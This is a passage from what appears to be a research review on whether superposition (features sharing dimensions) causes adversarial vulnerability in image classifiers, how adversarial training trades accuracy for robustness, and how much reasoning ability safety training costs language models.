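This agreement is less surprising than it may seem, because in a linear network the formula gives the direction in which the difference between two class scores rises fastest, and PGD is designed to find such directions. A team that independently replicated the toy experiments found that attacks matched the formula even in networks without compression, where the attacks caused no errors. The team also compared PGD with random changes that fooled the network, a stricter test than comparing it with random directions. These changes had cosine similarities of 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 with the predicted attack in the three sizes of network. PGD matched much better, at about 1.00, but some of that similarity comes just from the attack succeeding.

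### Removing the compression

Removing superposition provides better evidence that it causes the vulnerability. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any attack size they tested. The four-dimensional version of the example predicts this result, since any change that alters the network's answer also alters the correct one. In another test, they kept one class's direction perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs.

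They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy, the percentage of inputs the network still classifies correctly under attack. The replication team repeated the measurement.

| Classes per dimension | Two dimensions, original | Two dimensions, replication | Five dimensions, original | Five dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
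| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Robust accuracy falls steadily in all four columns. The original figures for one class per dimension are below 100 even though no attack succeeded, presumably because inputs the network misclassified before any attack also lower robust accuracy.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that crowding causes vulnerability and that, at the same level of crowding, a wider layer is more robust. The replication supports the first conclusion but does not consistently support the second. With two classes per dimension, the five-dimensional networks were less robust than the two-dimensional ones, and with three classes per dimension, they were about equally robust. The replication team trained its networks for longer and used a stronger attack with several random starting points. The original paper describes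 such an attack, but the team found that the released code omitted the random starts.

In both the table and the replication, raising the number of classes per dimension at a fixed width required adding classes, which also makes the task harder and gives an attacker more wrong answers to aim for. Neither result alone therefore shows how much of the fall in robust accuracy comes from overlap. The tests with perpendicular directions are better evidence of overlap's effect, but they apply only to a task whose correct answer depends on the inputs in the same simple way as the network's scores.

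### Why one attack can fool several networks

An attack designed for one network often fools a separately trained one. Overlapping features can explain this if the two networks arrange their features similarly. Stevinson and colleagues show that rotating all of a network's directions together does not change the best attack, because the rotation preserves every inner product in the formula. Two networks can therefore have entirely different weights and still share their weaknesses if the angles between their features are the same.

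If the angles differ, the attack can fail. Suppose a second network puts class 1 opposite class 4 and class 2 opposite class 3. In the four-class example, its readings for classes 1 and 2 before the attack are 0.50 and 0.40, the same as in the original network. The attack leaves both readings unchanged, because its changes to classes 3 and 4 now cancel its changes to classes 1 and 2.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which inputs tended to be active together in the training data. For each version of the data, they compared 45 pairs of networks that started from different random weights.

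When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their classes in different ways, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred from one network to another. When the classes came in pairs whose inputs were active together, the arrangements were more alike and 33 percent of attacks transferred, though the rate varied widely between pairs of networks. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, apart from rotation, and 98 percent of attacks transferred. For six classes in two dimensions, the correlation between different networks' class overlaps rose from 0.18 to 0.47 to 0.92 across these three cases.

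The replication team found the same order but different amounts of transfer for the paired and ring-shaped data, which it attributes to different parameter choices. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that networks arrive at a shared arrangement because each separates features that are often active together, so that they interfere less. The replication team saw this separation when the network had enough room, but in a very tight bottleneck such features moved towards a shared direction. Correlations in the data may therefore determine the geometry without always reducing interference.

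In image classifiers, the evidence for this account of transfer is indirect. Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained on the same images from different random starts developed similar overlaps between classes, with correlations of 0.80 or more. For example, they placed cats close to dogs. But the researchers measured transfer only in the toy networks, and the similarity disappeared in a stronger model, a classifier trained on millions of images and then adapted to a ten-class dataset. That model reached nearly perfect accuracy and spaced the classes about evenly, in an order that varied from run to run. If attacks transfer between models like this one, something other than the arrangement of the final classes must explain it, perhaps features that earlier layers share.

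### What attacks on image classifiers look like

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information across them. They trained these networks from scratch on standard sets of small photographs, including CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Just before the output, they inserted a bottleneck with two to ten dimensions for CIFAR-10 and more for datasets with more classes. Each class has a known direction in this bottleneck, so the researchers could measure the overlaps without first searching for features. Their attacks changed each pixel value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

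For every successful attack, the study measured how much the altered pixels raised or lowered the score of each class other than the original and the target. It compared these changes with the ones predicted from each class's overlap with the original and target classes. For example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", consistent with the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between actual and predicted changes fell from 0.89 in two dimensions to 0.16 in ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 in 20 dimensions to 0.34 in 100.

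Some of this correlation follows from the design. All the class scores depend on the bottleneck, so any shift there that changes one class's score also changes the scores of overlapping classes. In two dimensions, few directions lead from "truck" to "car". In ten dimensions, the ten classes are nearly perpendicular, so there is little overlap to shape the attack. The correlation therefore describes the form of a successful attack, not how easily an attacker can find one.

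For that, one needs accuracy under attack, which Stevinson and colleagues report in an appendix. These are their results for CIFAR-10:

| Bottleneck dimensions | Average class overlap | Correlation with attack | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

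Widening the bottleneck cut the average overlap by four fifths but hardly changed accuracy under attack. The widest bottleneck kept about 15 percent of the accuracy it had without an attack, compared with 20 percent for the narrowest.

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability is not simply due to a lack of capacity. As the bottleneck narrowed, accuracy on images with blur, noise or bad weather fell from 77.2 to 50.2 percent, roughly in line with accuracy on clean images, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. The argument is fair, but the same figures are also evidence against overlap between classes being the main source of vulnerability in these models. The attack may have been so strong that almost any ordinary network would fail, and a weaker one might reveal a difference. It is also possible that the attack exploits overlapping features in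 earlier layers, which the bottleneck leaves in place.

### Does packing the classes together cost accuracy?

In the vision transformers, a tight bottleneck also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. In Second Look Research's *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability*, a set of 80 models trained for the same independent replication, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.0 percent with two bottleneck dimensions and 89.9 percent with ten.

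Two dimensions do not make this loss inevitable, however. When Second Look Research trained the same architecture on adversarial examples, accuracy on clean images with two dimensions was 78.4 percent, though the group treats this as an observation from its own runs and not as an established result. Stevinson and colleagues repeated their experiment with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which reached 94.5 percent accuracy with two dimensions and 97.2 percent with ten. Its average class overlap fell from 0.60 to 0.12, almost exactly as in the transformers, and the correlation between overlap and attacks fell from 0.80 to 0.33. The link between overlap and the form of an attack therefore does not depend on poor accuracy. They did not report ResNet-50's accuracy under attack, so these results cannot show whether the extra overlap made it less robust.

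Even without a built-in bottleneck, a network can crowd its classes into far fewer dimensions than its layer has. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers whose final representation had 384 dimensions, using different amounts of weight decay. They then counted the dimensions needed to capture 95 percent of the variation in each model's activations. Under the weakest weight decay, the count was 29 and the correlation between overlap and attack was 0.14. Under the strongest, the count was 6 and the correlation was 0.79.

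In the toy networks of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, strong enough weight decay reduced superposition by making the network drop its rarer features. A classifier cannot drop a class without getting that class wrong, so when weight decay leaves it with fewer dimensions, the classes have to share them. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that ordinary weight decay may create adversarial weaknesses in this way. Their experiment only partly supports this, because they again measured the form of the attacks and not how often the models withstood them.

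### How much of the problem superposition explains

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. An attacker will use whichever weakness needs the smallest change, which may not be an overlap between features. A network without superposition could still rely on input patterns that predict the correct answer but are easy to alter. Elhage and colleagues were also hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are convincing explanations that do not involve it.

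Gorton and Lewis go further and consider superposition a possible primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. They used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of interference in ResNet18, another image classifier. In the network's last stage, an ordinary image activated about 126 autoencoder features on average, whereas an image altered by PGD activated about 351. Such an increase would be expected if the attack worked by nudging many features at once. But a simpler one-step attack left the number almost unchanged, at 128, and an autoencoder may also use more features to describe any activation vector unlike those it has learned to reconstruct, so the increase does not show that interference caused the wrong answer.

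The decisive experiment would change only the amount of superposition in a trained image or language model and measure the effect on robustness. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody has a method for this. In real models they could test only the reverse, using adversarial training to change robustness and then looking for an effect on superposition. The bottleneck experiments come closer, but they control overlap only between the final classes, not among the many unlabelled features in earlier layers.

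Stevinson and colleagues cite evidence that larger models tend to be more robust, but only weakly, even though they have more room for separate feature directions. They suggest that a larger model also learns more features, because text and images contain a long tail of rare but useful ones, and that these fill the extra room instead of letting the existing features spread apart. If they are right, width alone will not remove the overlap. Training would also have to keep some of that room unused.

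## What training for robustness costs, and what it does to overlapping features

Adversarial training makes a network more robust by training it on attacks. For each batch of training inputs, an algorithm such as PGD searches for small changes that increase the network's error, and the training step then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed inputs. Ordinary training minimises the average loss L(x, y) over inputs x with correct answers y. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of

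max L(x + δ, y)

where the maximum covers every change δ within the attacker's limit.

The search for adversarial examples makes training slower, and a robust network may need more data. It also usually ends up less accurate on unaltered inputs (its "clean accuracy"). *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when there are few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As the number of examples grew, the improvement shrank and then became a loss.

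If attackers exploit overlap between features, this loss could result from removing the overlap. But it could also come from the task itself or from the training method, in which case we could learn little from it about shared representations.

### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The correct answer y is either +1 or −1. Each input has one reliable feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d weak features. Each weak feature is a random number from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

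Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the correct sign only about 51 percent of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only 0.01, so it has the correct sign more than 99 percent of the time. A classifier that uses this average is therefore more accurate than one that uses the reliable feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here, can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. Their average then has the wrong sign more than 99 percent of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

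A cleverer classifier cannot avoid the problem. On 5 percent of ordinary inputs, the reliable feature is wrong and conflicts with the weak ones, so a very accurate classifier must usually follow the weak features when there is a conflict. The attack creates the same kind of conflict on the other 95 percent of inputs, where the reliable feature is right. If a classifier is 99 percent accurate, it can follow the reliable feature in at most one conflict out of five, even if all its errors fall on those conflicts. Under attack, it is then right on at most a fifth of the 95 percent, or 19 percent of all inputs. For a classifier that is 96 percent accurate, the limit is 76 percent. In general, a classifier with error rate e has an accuracy under attack of at most

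e × p/(1 − p)

A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is 95 percent accurate with or without the attack. A classifier can therefore be robust in this task while giving up less than five percentage points of accuracy, but gaining those last few points removes almost all the robustness.

The limit applies to every classifier, including a network with unlimited width and perpendicular feature directions, and more training data would not change it. Therefore, an accuracy loss under adversarial training is not by itself evidence of superposition.

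Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in simple linear classifiers trained on MNIST. The standard classifier gave some weight to pixels weakly related to the label, while the robust one gave them none. They also made a classifier robust without adversarial training by restricting it to the more predictive pixels. As they allowed more pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

### Whether real images leave room for both

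Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the conflict is not inherent in image classification. They measured the distance between images from different classes as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared these distances with the usual attack size in research on each dataset.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual attack size |
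|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

In every row, the distances are more than twice the attack size. The last two datasets contained a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, which Yang and colleagues treated as exceptions.

They then proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and an attacker changes an image by less than r. The altered image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so a classifier that chooses the nearest class will be right.

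Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that studies of robustness can seem to contradict each other when they only define it differently. Both teams here use the same definition, counting an answer as robust only if it is correct and stays correct under attack. They disagree about whether real data resemble the constructed task. Yang and colleagues point out that the classes in that task are not separated, because a normal distribution has no upper or lower limit and inputs with different answers can be arbitrarily close.

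However, a finite sample from that task would look well separated too. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of them, far more than the attack size of 0.06. Large distances between the images in a dataset therefore don't show that a classifier can be accurate and robust on new images. The nearest-class classifier requires the full extent of each class, but a real network is trained only on examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured particular datasets rather than the distributions behind them. As a proof of concept, they also built networks that were accurate and robust on some of the datasets, but they left open how to train such networks with existing methods.

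Their training experiments are better evidence that current methods are partly to blame. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 99.8 percent of its training images correctly without an attack and about 93 percent under attack. On test images, it scored 83.5 and 43.5 percent. An ordinary network scored 93.8 percent on unaltered test images and zero under attack. The robust network evidently had enough capacity to fit its training images robustly, but much of what it learned did not carry over to new images.

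Yang and colleagues added dropout to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output when an attacker alters the input. In one setting, accuracy under attack rose from 54.4 to 62.4 percent on SVHN and from 46.6 to 49.0 percent on CIFAR-10. The loss of clean accuracy relative to ordinary training fell from 4.0 to 2.6 points on SVHN and from 8.3 to 7.4 points on CIFAR-10. Better training can recover some of the lost clean accuracy, but most of the loss remained in these experiments.

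In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found another avoidable loss of clean accuracy. They identified training images so close to a decision boundary that an attack a tenth of the usual size could change the network's answer. Using weaker attacks on these images during training barely changed the final network's robustness, and a suitable choice of strength improved its clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images made the network much less robust. Wang and colleagues suggest that full-strength attacks on images near the boundary complicate the boundary without teaching the network anything it can use on new images. They report that a training method based on this idea balances accuracy and robustness better than 14 recent methods.

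### Useful patterns that are easy to change

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that real images contain many patterns like the weak features in the constructed task, and called them non-robust features. In this literature, a feature is a pattern in the data that helps predict the answer, whether or not a network gives it a direction in activation space. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) defines a feature as robust if it still indicates the correct class after a small adversarial change, and as non-robust if the change makes it indicate a different class. People generally cannot recognise non-robust features, which look like noise when researchers isolate them.

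Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiments behind this idea in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. In one of them, they slightly altered each training image until a network assigned it to the next class in a fixed order, then labeled it with that class. If frogs follow dogs in the order, a picture that looks like a dog gets the label "frog". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. If the new network had learned only from the visible content, it should have called every dog a frog. But it classified ordinary images better than chance, so it must have learned something predictive from the tiny alterations.

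On this account, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because it makes a network discard useful information. A larger network would not necessarily avoid the loss, since the problem is in the patterns themselves, not in how the network stores them. But non-robust features can also mislead a network. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes a set of unaltered test images that robust models classify more accurately than standard models do, apparently because these features lead the standard models to the wrong class.

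Gorton and Lewis interpret the relabelling experiment differently. In a network with superposition, an attack on one feature works by slightly activating many others, which may be useful. A new network trained on the altered images could therefore learn useful features from them, even if no fragile pattern in the original images caused the attack to work.

Crawford and colleagues found that non-robust features do not explain all adversarial examples. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starts and checked whether attacks on the original also changed the copies' outputs. When an attack transferred in this way, they took it to be exploiting a non-robust feature that all the networks had learned from the data. They attributed the other attacks to adversarial bugs, or blind spots of one particular network. In standard networks, a sizeable share of successful weak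 attacks relied on bugs, while most stronger attacks used non-robust features. After random cropping, rotation and similar changes to the attacked images, the network returned to the original class for 86 percent of attacks designed not to transfer, compared with less than 5 percent of ordinary attacks.

Adversarial training made non-robust features harder to exploit and also protected networks against bugs. Since a bug isn't a useful pattern, removing it need not reduce accuracy, so networks may gain some robustness without losing capability.

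However, this test can't separate non-robust features from superposition, because transfer shows only that networks share a weakness. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, attacks exploited overlap between features in every case. Nearly all of them transferred between networks that arranged their features alike, but few transferred between networks that arranged them differently. The test would count most of the attacks in the first group as exploiting patterns in the data and most of those in the second as bugs.

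### How large the loss is now

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. The robust models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of strong attacks. The gaps below include only models for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture. The other averages cover all the models in each row.

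| Dataset and attack limit | Average clean accuracy of robust models (%) | Average accuracy under attack (%) | Average gap in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel value changed by up to 8 out of 255 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total length of the change up to 0.5 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel value changed by up to 8 out of 255 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −14.0 |
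| ImageNet, each pixel value changed by up to 4 out of 255 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −8.5 |

The average robust model is clearly less accurate than the ordinary one in all four rows, although one robust ImageNet model was 0.4 points more accurate. These comparisons are not controlled, because the ordinary accuracies come from different publications and training procedures. For ImageNet, Bunzel used networks trained with an older recipe, so the gap might be larger with a newer one.

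The average clean accuracy of robust models on ImageNet rose from 62.6 percent for those published in 2019 to 77.4 percent for those published in 2024, the most recent year on the leaderboard. On CIFAR-10, the model with the highest accuracy under per-pixel attacks scored 93.6 percent on clean images and 75.3 percent under attack. The best ordinary model scored 99.5 percent on clean images.

The loss is also larger on harder tasks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both contain small photographs, with the same image size and per-pixel attack limit, but the average gap is nearly twice as large with 100 classes as with ten. Networks may have less spare capacity when they must distinguish more classes, or telling similar classes apart may depend more on non-robust features.

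### Evidence that robust training reduces superposition

If overlap makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training might reduce it. Gorton and Lewis tested this in their toy model, which compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions. They trained one set of networks normally and another on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs, using perturbations a tenth as long as the average input vector. At the same level of feature sparsity, the adversarially trained networks represented fewer features per dimension. In one pair, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the normally trained network as in the adversarially trained one.

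The robust networks often resisted attacks better than we would expect from their remaining superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable to attack than others. Their conjecture fits Stevinson and colleagues' three-class example, in which two arrangements with the same total overlap were not equally vulnerable.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) reproduced the main result and found that the robust networks reduced superposition by representing fewer features. The experiment covered four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90, which Elimadi chose because the effect was consistent there. When features were even rarer, at sparsity levels of 0.98 and above, networks kept every feature under both kinds of training.

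Elimadi then made 30 features strong by multiplying their original values by 6, and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. At every sparsity level, the adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, the ordinary networks kept all 100. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making networks discard non-robust features, which would connect the two explanations of adversarial examples.

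The experiment's settings make this outcome very likely. An attack has a length of roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker can erase or imitate a weak feature completely. The network also loses little by dropping a weak feature, because its values are so small. The experiment shows how robustness could reduce both overlap and capability, but not how often networks trained on real data face the same choice.

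Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet-18 image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. They could not count these networks' true features, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and measured the reconstruction error. With the same number of active dictionary entries (8, 16 or 32), the error was lower for more robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition, because activations should be harder to reconstruct when they contain more features. They could think of no other change in the networks that would lower the error.

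A network can also become easier to reconstruct by using fewer dimensions, even if its features then overlap more. In Stevinson and colleagues' experiments, strong weight decay confined most of the variation in a transformer's activations to six dimensions. An autoencoder with eight active entries could reconstruct almost everything in a space that small. Low reconstruction error may therefore mean that a network has less to represent, rather than that its features overlap less.

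Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, there is a "fundamental and unavoidable trade-off". Superposition lets a network act like a much larger one, so removing it to gain robustness would give up that advantage. The argument depends on robust networks always having less superposition.

### Evidence that it can add features

Bereska and colleagues tested that assumption and found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. They measured superposition by training a sparse autoencoder on a layer and adding up how strongly each dictionary entry was active over many inputs. If pᵢ is entry i's share of the total, the number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

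F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Their measure of superposition is ψ = F/N, where N is the number of neurons in the layer. Suppose an autoencoder uses four entries to describe a layer of two neurons. If each entry accounts for a quarter of the total activation, F is 4 and ψ is 2. If one accounts for 70 percent and the others for 10 percent each, F is about 2.6 and ψ is about 1.3. Rare or weak entries therefore count for less than common, strong ones. In 100 toy models with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated directly from the weights.

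Bereska and colleagues then trained networks of various sizes against PGD attacks of increasing strength. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a harder dataset of clothing images), and CIFAR-10, and varied the number of classes. On two-class tasks, the number of effective features rose to as much as twice that of an ordinary network. On ten-class tasks, it fell by up to 60 percent, especially in early layers. With three classes, it typically rose under moderate attacks and fell under stronger ones. Networks trained on Fashion-MNIST generally gained fewer features or lost more than those trained on MNIST.

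The effect of training for robustness also depended on network size. Among networks with a single hidden layer trained on MNIST, those with eight hidden neurons lost effective features whatever the number of classes, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, and late layers gained up to four times as many as before. The late layers no longer gained features when the network was a quarter of its usual width.

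Bereska and colleagues explain these results by comparing a network's capacity with the demands of its task. In what they call the abundance regime, capacity is plentiful and the network can add features that help it resist attacks. When capacity is scarce, it has to drop features, as in Gorton and Lewis's toy models. Bereska and colleagues suggest that early layers may represent fewer features because small pixel changes easily disturb the simple patterns these layers detect, while later layers respond to more meaningful properties and can safely represent more of them.

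Some results do not fully fit this explanation. Networks without convolutions sometimes had fewer effective features with two classes than with three, and the layers that shrank most differed between architectures. The results on ResNet-18's width cover only four sizes. Still, the overall pattern is hard to reconcile with the claim that adversarial training always reduces superposition.

### Comparing the two results

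The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Gorton and Lewis trained their autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas Bereska and colleagues' ResNet-18 networks distinguished only ten. If the balance between a network's capacity and its task's difficulty determines the outcome, the ImageNet networks are more likely to lose features. We can't tell from these experiments whether this explains the different results, because the studies also used different measures.

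Those measures could move in opposite directions in the same network. Reconstruction error depends on how well a few entries describe each activation vector, while the number of effective features depends on how many different entries the autoencoder uses across all the inputs. After adversarial training, eight entries might describe each image more accurately, but the entries might vary more from image to image. Gorton and Lewis would then find less superposition, and Bereska and colleagues would find more.

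Neither measure directly captures the angles between features. A rise in the number of effective features also doesn't show that a layer has more features than dimensions. If ψ goes from 0.3 to 0.6, the number of effective features has doubled, but there may still be no interference. Bereska and colleagues report most of their adversarial training results relative to an ordinary network, so an increase could mean more overlap in one layer and only better use of unused dimensions in another.

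Both studies also depend on the quality of their autoencoders, and Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders can miss most of the true features. Adversarial training could affect the autoencoder without changing the features. For example, a fixed sparsity penalty suppresses small activations more than large ones, so a change in the scale of a network's activations could alter the count. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each network's activations to reduce such effects. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the same settings for every network, but this does not guarantee that the autoencoders will be equally good.

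Even perfect measurements would leave the direction of cause uncertain. Both teams used adversarial training to change robustness and then examined the features. This can show that the training changes superposition, but not that the change in superposition made the network robust, because adversarial training also changes which patterns the network uses and how sharply its outputs vary. Bereska and colleagues leave this question open and propose testing it by limiting superposition through the architecture and then measuring robustness.

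If a robust network had more effective features, and those features really overlapped more, it would be a counterexample to the claim that robustness always requires less superposition. Overlap could still be harmful, because the network might arrange its features so that an attacker gains less from the overlap. Gorton and Lewis suspect this happens in some of their toy models.

### What spare capacity changes

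Whether shared representations force a network to trade accuracy for robustness depends on the network's size, its task and the attacks it must withstand. In a small network with a difficult task, resisting attacks may use capacity that would otherwise represent useful features. A larger network may have room for both. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network may need spare capacity to become robust without losing capability. However, counting features does not measure how much accuracy a network lost.

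In a small test on MNIST, Yang and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger network with several strengths of TRADES. Compared with ordinary training, the highest strength lowered the smaller network's clean accuracy from 99.2 percent to 97.5 percent. The larger network's clean accuracy did not fall (99.5 percent with ordinary training, 99.6 percent with TRADES), and it still classified 98.7 percent of images correctly under attack. At weaker settings, even the smaller network lost little or no accuracy, so the result depends on the training method as well as network size.

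Harder tasks do not yet have such a clear example. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison is a very large network, but its clean accuracy is almost six percentage points below the best ordinary model's. More capacity may close the gap, but making the network wider will not be enough if useful patterns in the images are fragile or if the training method does not produce robustness that carries over to new images.

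## Whether safety and capability use the same neurons and weights in language models

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and follow rules of behaviour. Like adversarial training for image classifiers, it often makes the model worse at other things, and researchers call this loss the alignment tax or safety tax. Some of the loss may be hard to avoid if safety and capability depend on the same neurons or weights. But poorly designed safety training can also reduce capability, so the size of the tax alone is weak evidence of how many neurons or weights the two share.

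### How much capability safety training costs

The simplest way to measure the tax is to test a model before and after safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, write J(θ₀) for the model's average score on reasoning tasks with its original weights and J(θ) for its score afterwards. The tax is then

T = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

The tax is 5 points if the score falls from 65 to 60 percent, and zero if the score rises. A later section describes a geometric definition of the tax as an angle.

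Early measurements came from ordinary chat models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which training on human preferences made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. More recent work focuses on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-Instruct on worked solutions. They fine-tuned it with five passes through 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, using one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every refusal follows the same short piece of reasoning, while SafeChain's examples contain long reasoning about each question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests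 (AIME24 and MATH500) and one graduate-level science test (GPQA), and the percentage of 1,000 new harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
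| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points, which left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points but removed only half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

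The results for two other models are less consistent. On GPQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 15.2 points with DirectRefusal but only 1.0 with SafeChain. LIMO-32B lost 8.1 points with SafeChain, yet its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

### How far the cost depends on the training data

Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain did so little damage to the DeepSeek model they tested because its reasoning came from a larger DeepSeek model. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They used a smaller reasoning model, s1.1-7B, to rewrite the reasoning and refusals from three safety datasets in its own words. If a rewritten passage was too long or commented on the rewriting task, they used the original instead. For each dataset, they then fine-tuned one copy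 of the model on the original version and another on the rewritten version.

Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8 percent on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to an average of 38.3 percent of harmful prompts across three safety tests.

| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original wording (%) | Reasoning, rewritten (%) | Safe responses, original wording (%) | Safe responses, rewritten (%) |
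|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal and more than half of the loss from R1-ACT, but only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. The network and the requests it had to refuse were the same with and without rewriting, so most of the loss from DirectRefusal was not necessary for learning to refuse. The remaining loss of 9 to 16 points could still come from shared neurons or weights, though better data might reduce it further.

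Xie and colleagues also found that a model lost more reasoning ability the further its outputs moved from those of the original model. Training on ten examples was enough to make the model refuse effectively. Xie and colleagues suggest that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. If so, training on a full dataset may change the network far more than refusal requires.

Accuracy fell most in mathematics in these experiments. With the original DirectRefusal data, it fell from 81.4 to 10.2 percent on MATH500 and from 81.0 to 26.6 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, it fell only from 39.9 to 25.8 percent, but guessing would score about 25 percent. The smaller drop therefore doesn't show that the model retained scientific knowledge better than mathematical ability.

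Some of the measured loss may not be a loss of ability. Even before safety training, the reasoning model s1.1-7B scored 28.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model of the same size, scored 57.4 percent. s1.1-7B probably scored lower because it often failed to give a usable answer within the 5,000-token limit, rather than because it knew half as much. Safety training that changes the length or format of a model's answers could therefore change its score even if the model can still solve the problems.

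### Methods that report little or no loss

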